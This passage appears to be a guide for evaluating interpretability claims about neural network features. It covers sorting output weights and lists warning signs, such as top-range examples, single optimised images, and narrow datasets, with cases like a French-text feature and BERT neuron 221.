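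Large weights aren't always wrong. A feature for Chinese text in the same model has sensible tokens at the top of its list. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by their estimated effect on real text, the Arabic tokens moved down the French feature's list, but some harmful weights stayed near the top. Most feature pages don't offer this sorting, but readers can still check whether the listed tokens ever follow the highlighted words in the examples.

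### Warning signs

- All the examples come from the top of the unit's range. An outside researcher estimated that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's name fits fewer than 10% of its activations.
- The evidence is a single optimised image. One image of 4a:143 suggested the tops of dogs' heads, but the unit mostly responds to fur.
- The claim is that one unit is built from others, and the page shows no connections. The weights for 4c:447 include an input that OpenAI's example left out.
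- Someone calls a unit *the* feature for a subject. A/1/3450 skips "al-" and the first half of split letters.
- The raised tokens blend into the main hump, or never follow the examples in real text. The French feature's list begins with Arabic.
- The raised tokens are just variants of the word that activates the unit, and the layer is an early one. The feature with forms of "primary" on its list mostly produced "school".
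- Every example is the same word. Many features of the control with shuffled weights look just as tidy.
- The examples come from one narrow collection of text. Neuron 221 in BERT seemed to be about songs, historical dates or luggage, depending on the collection.
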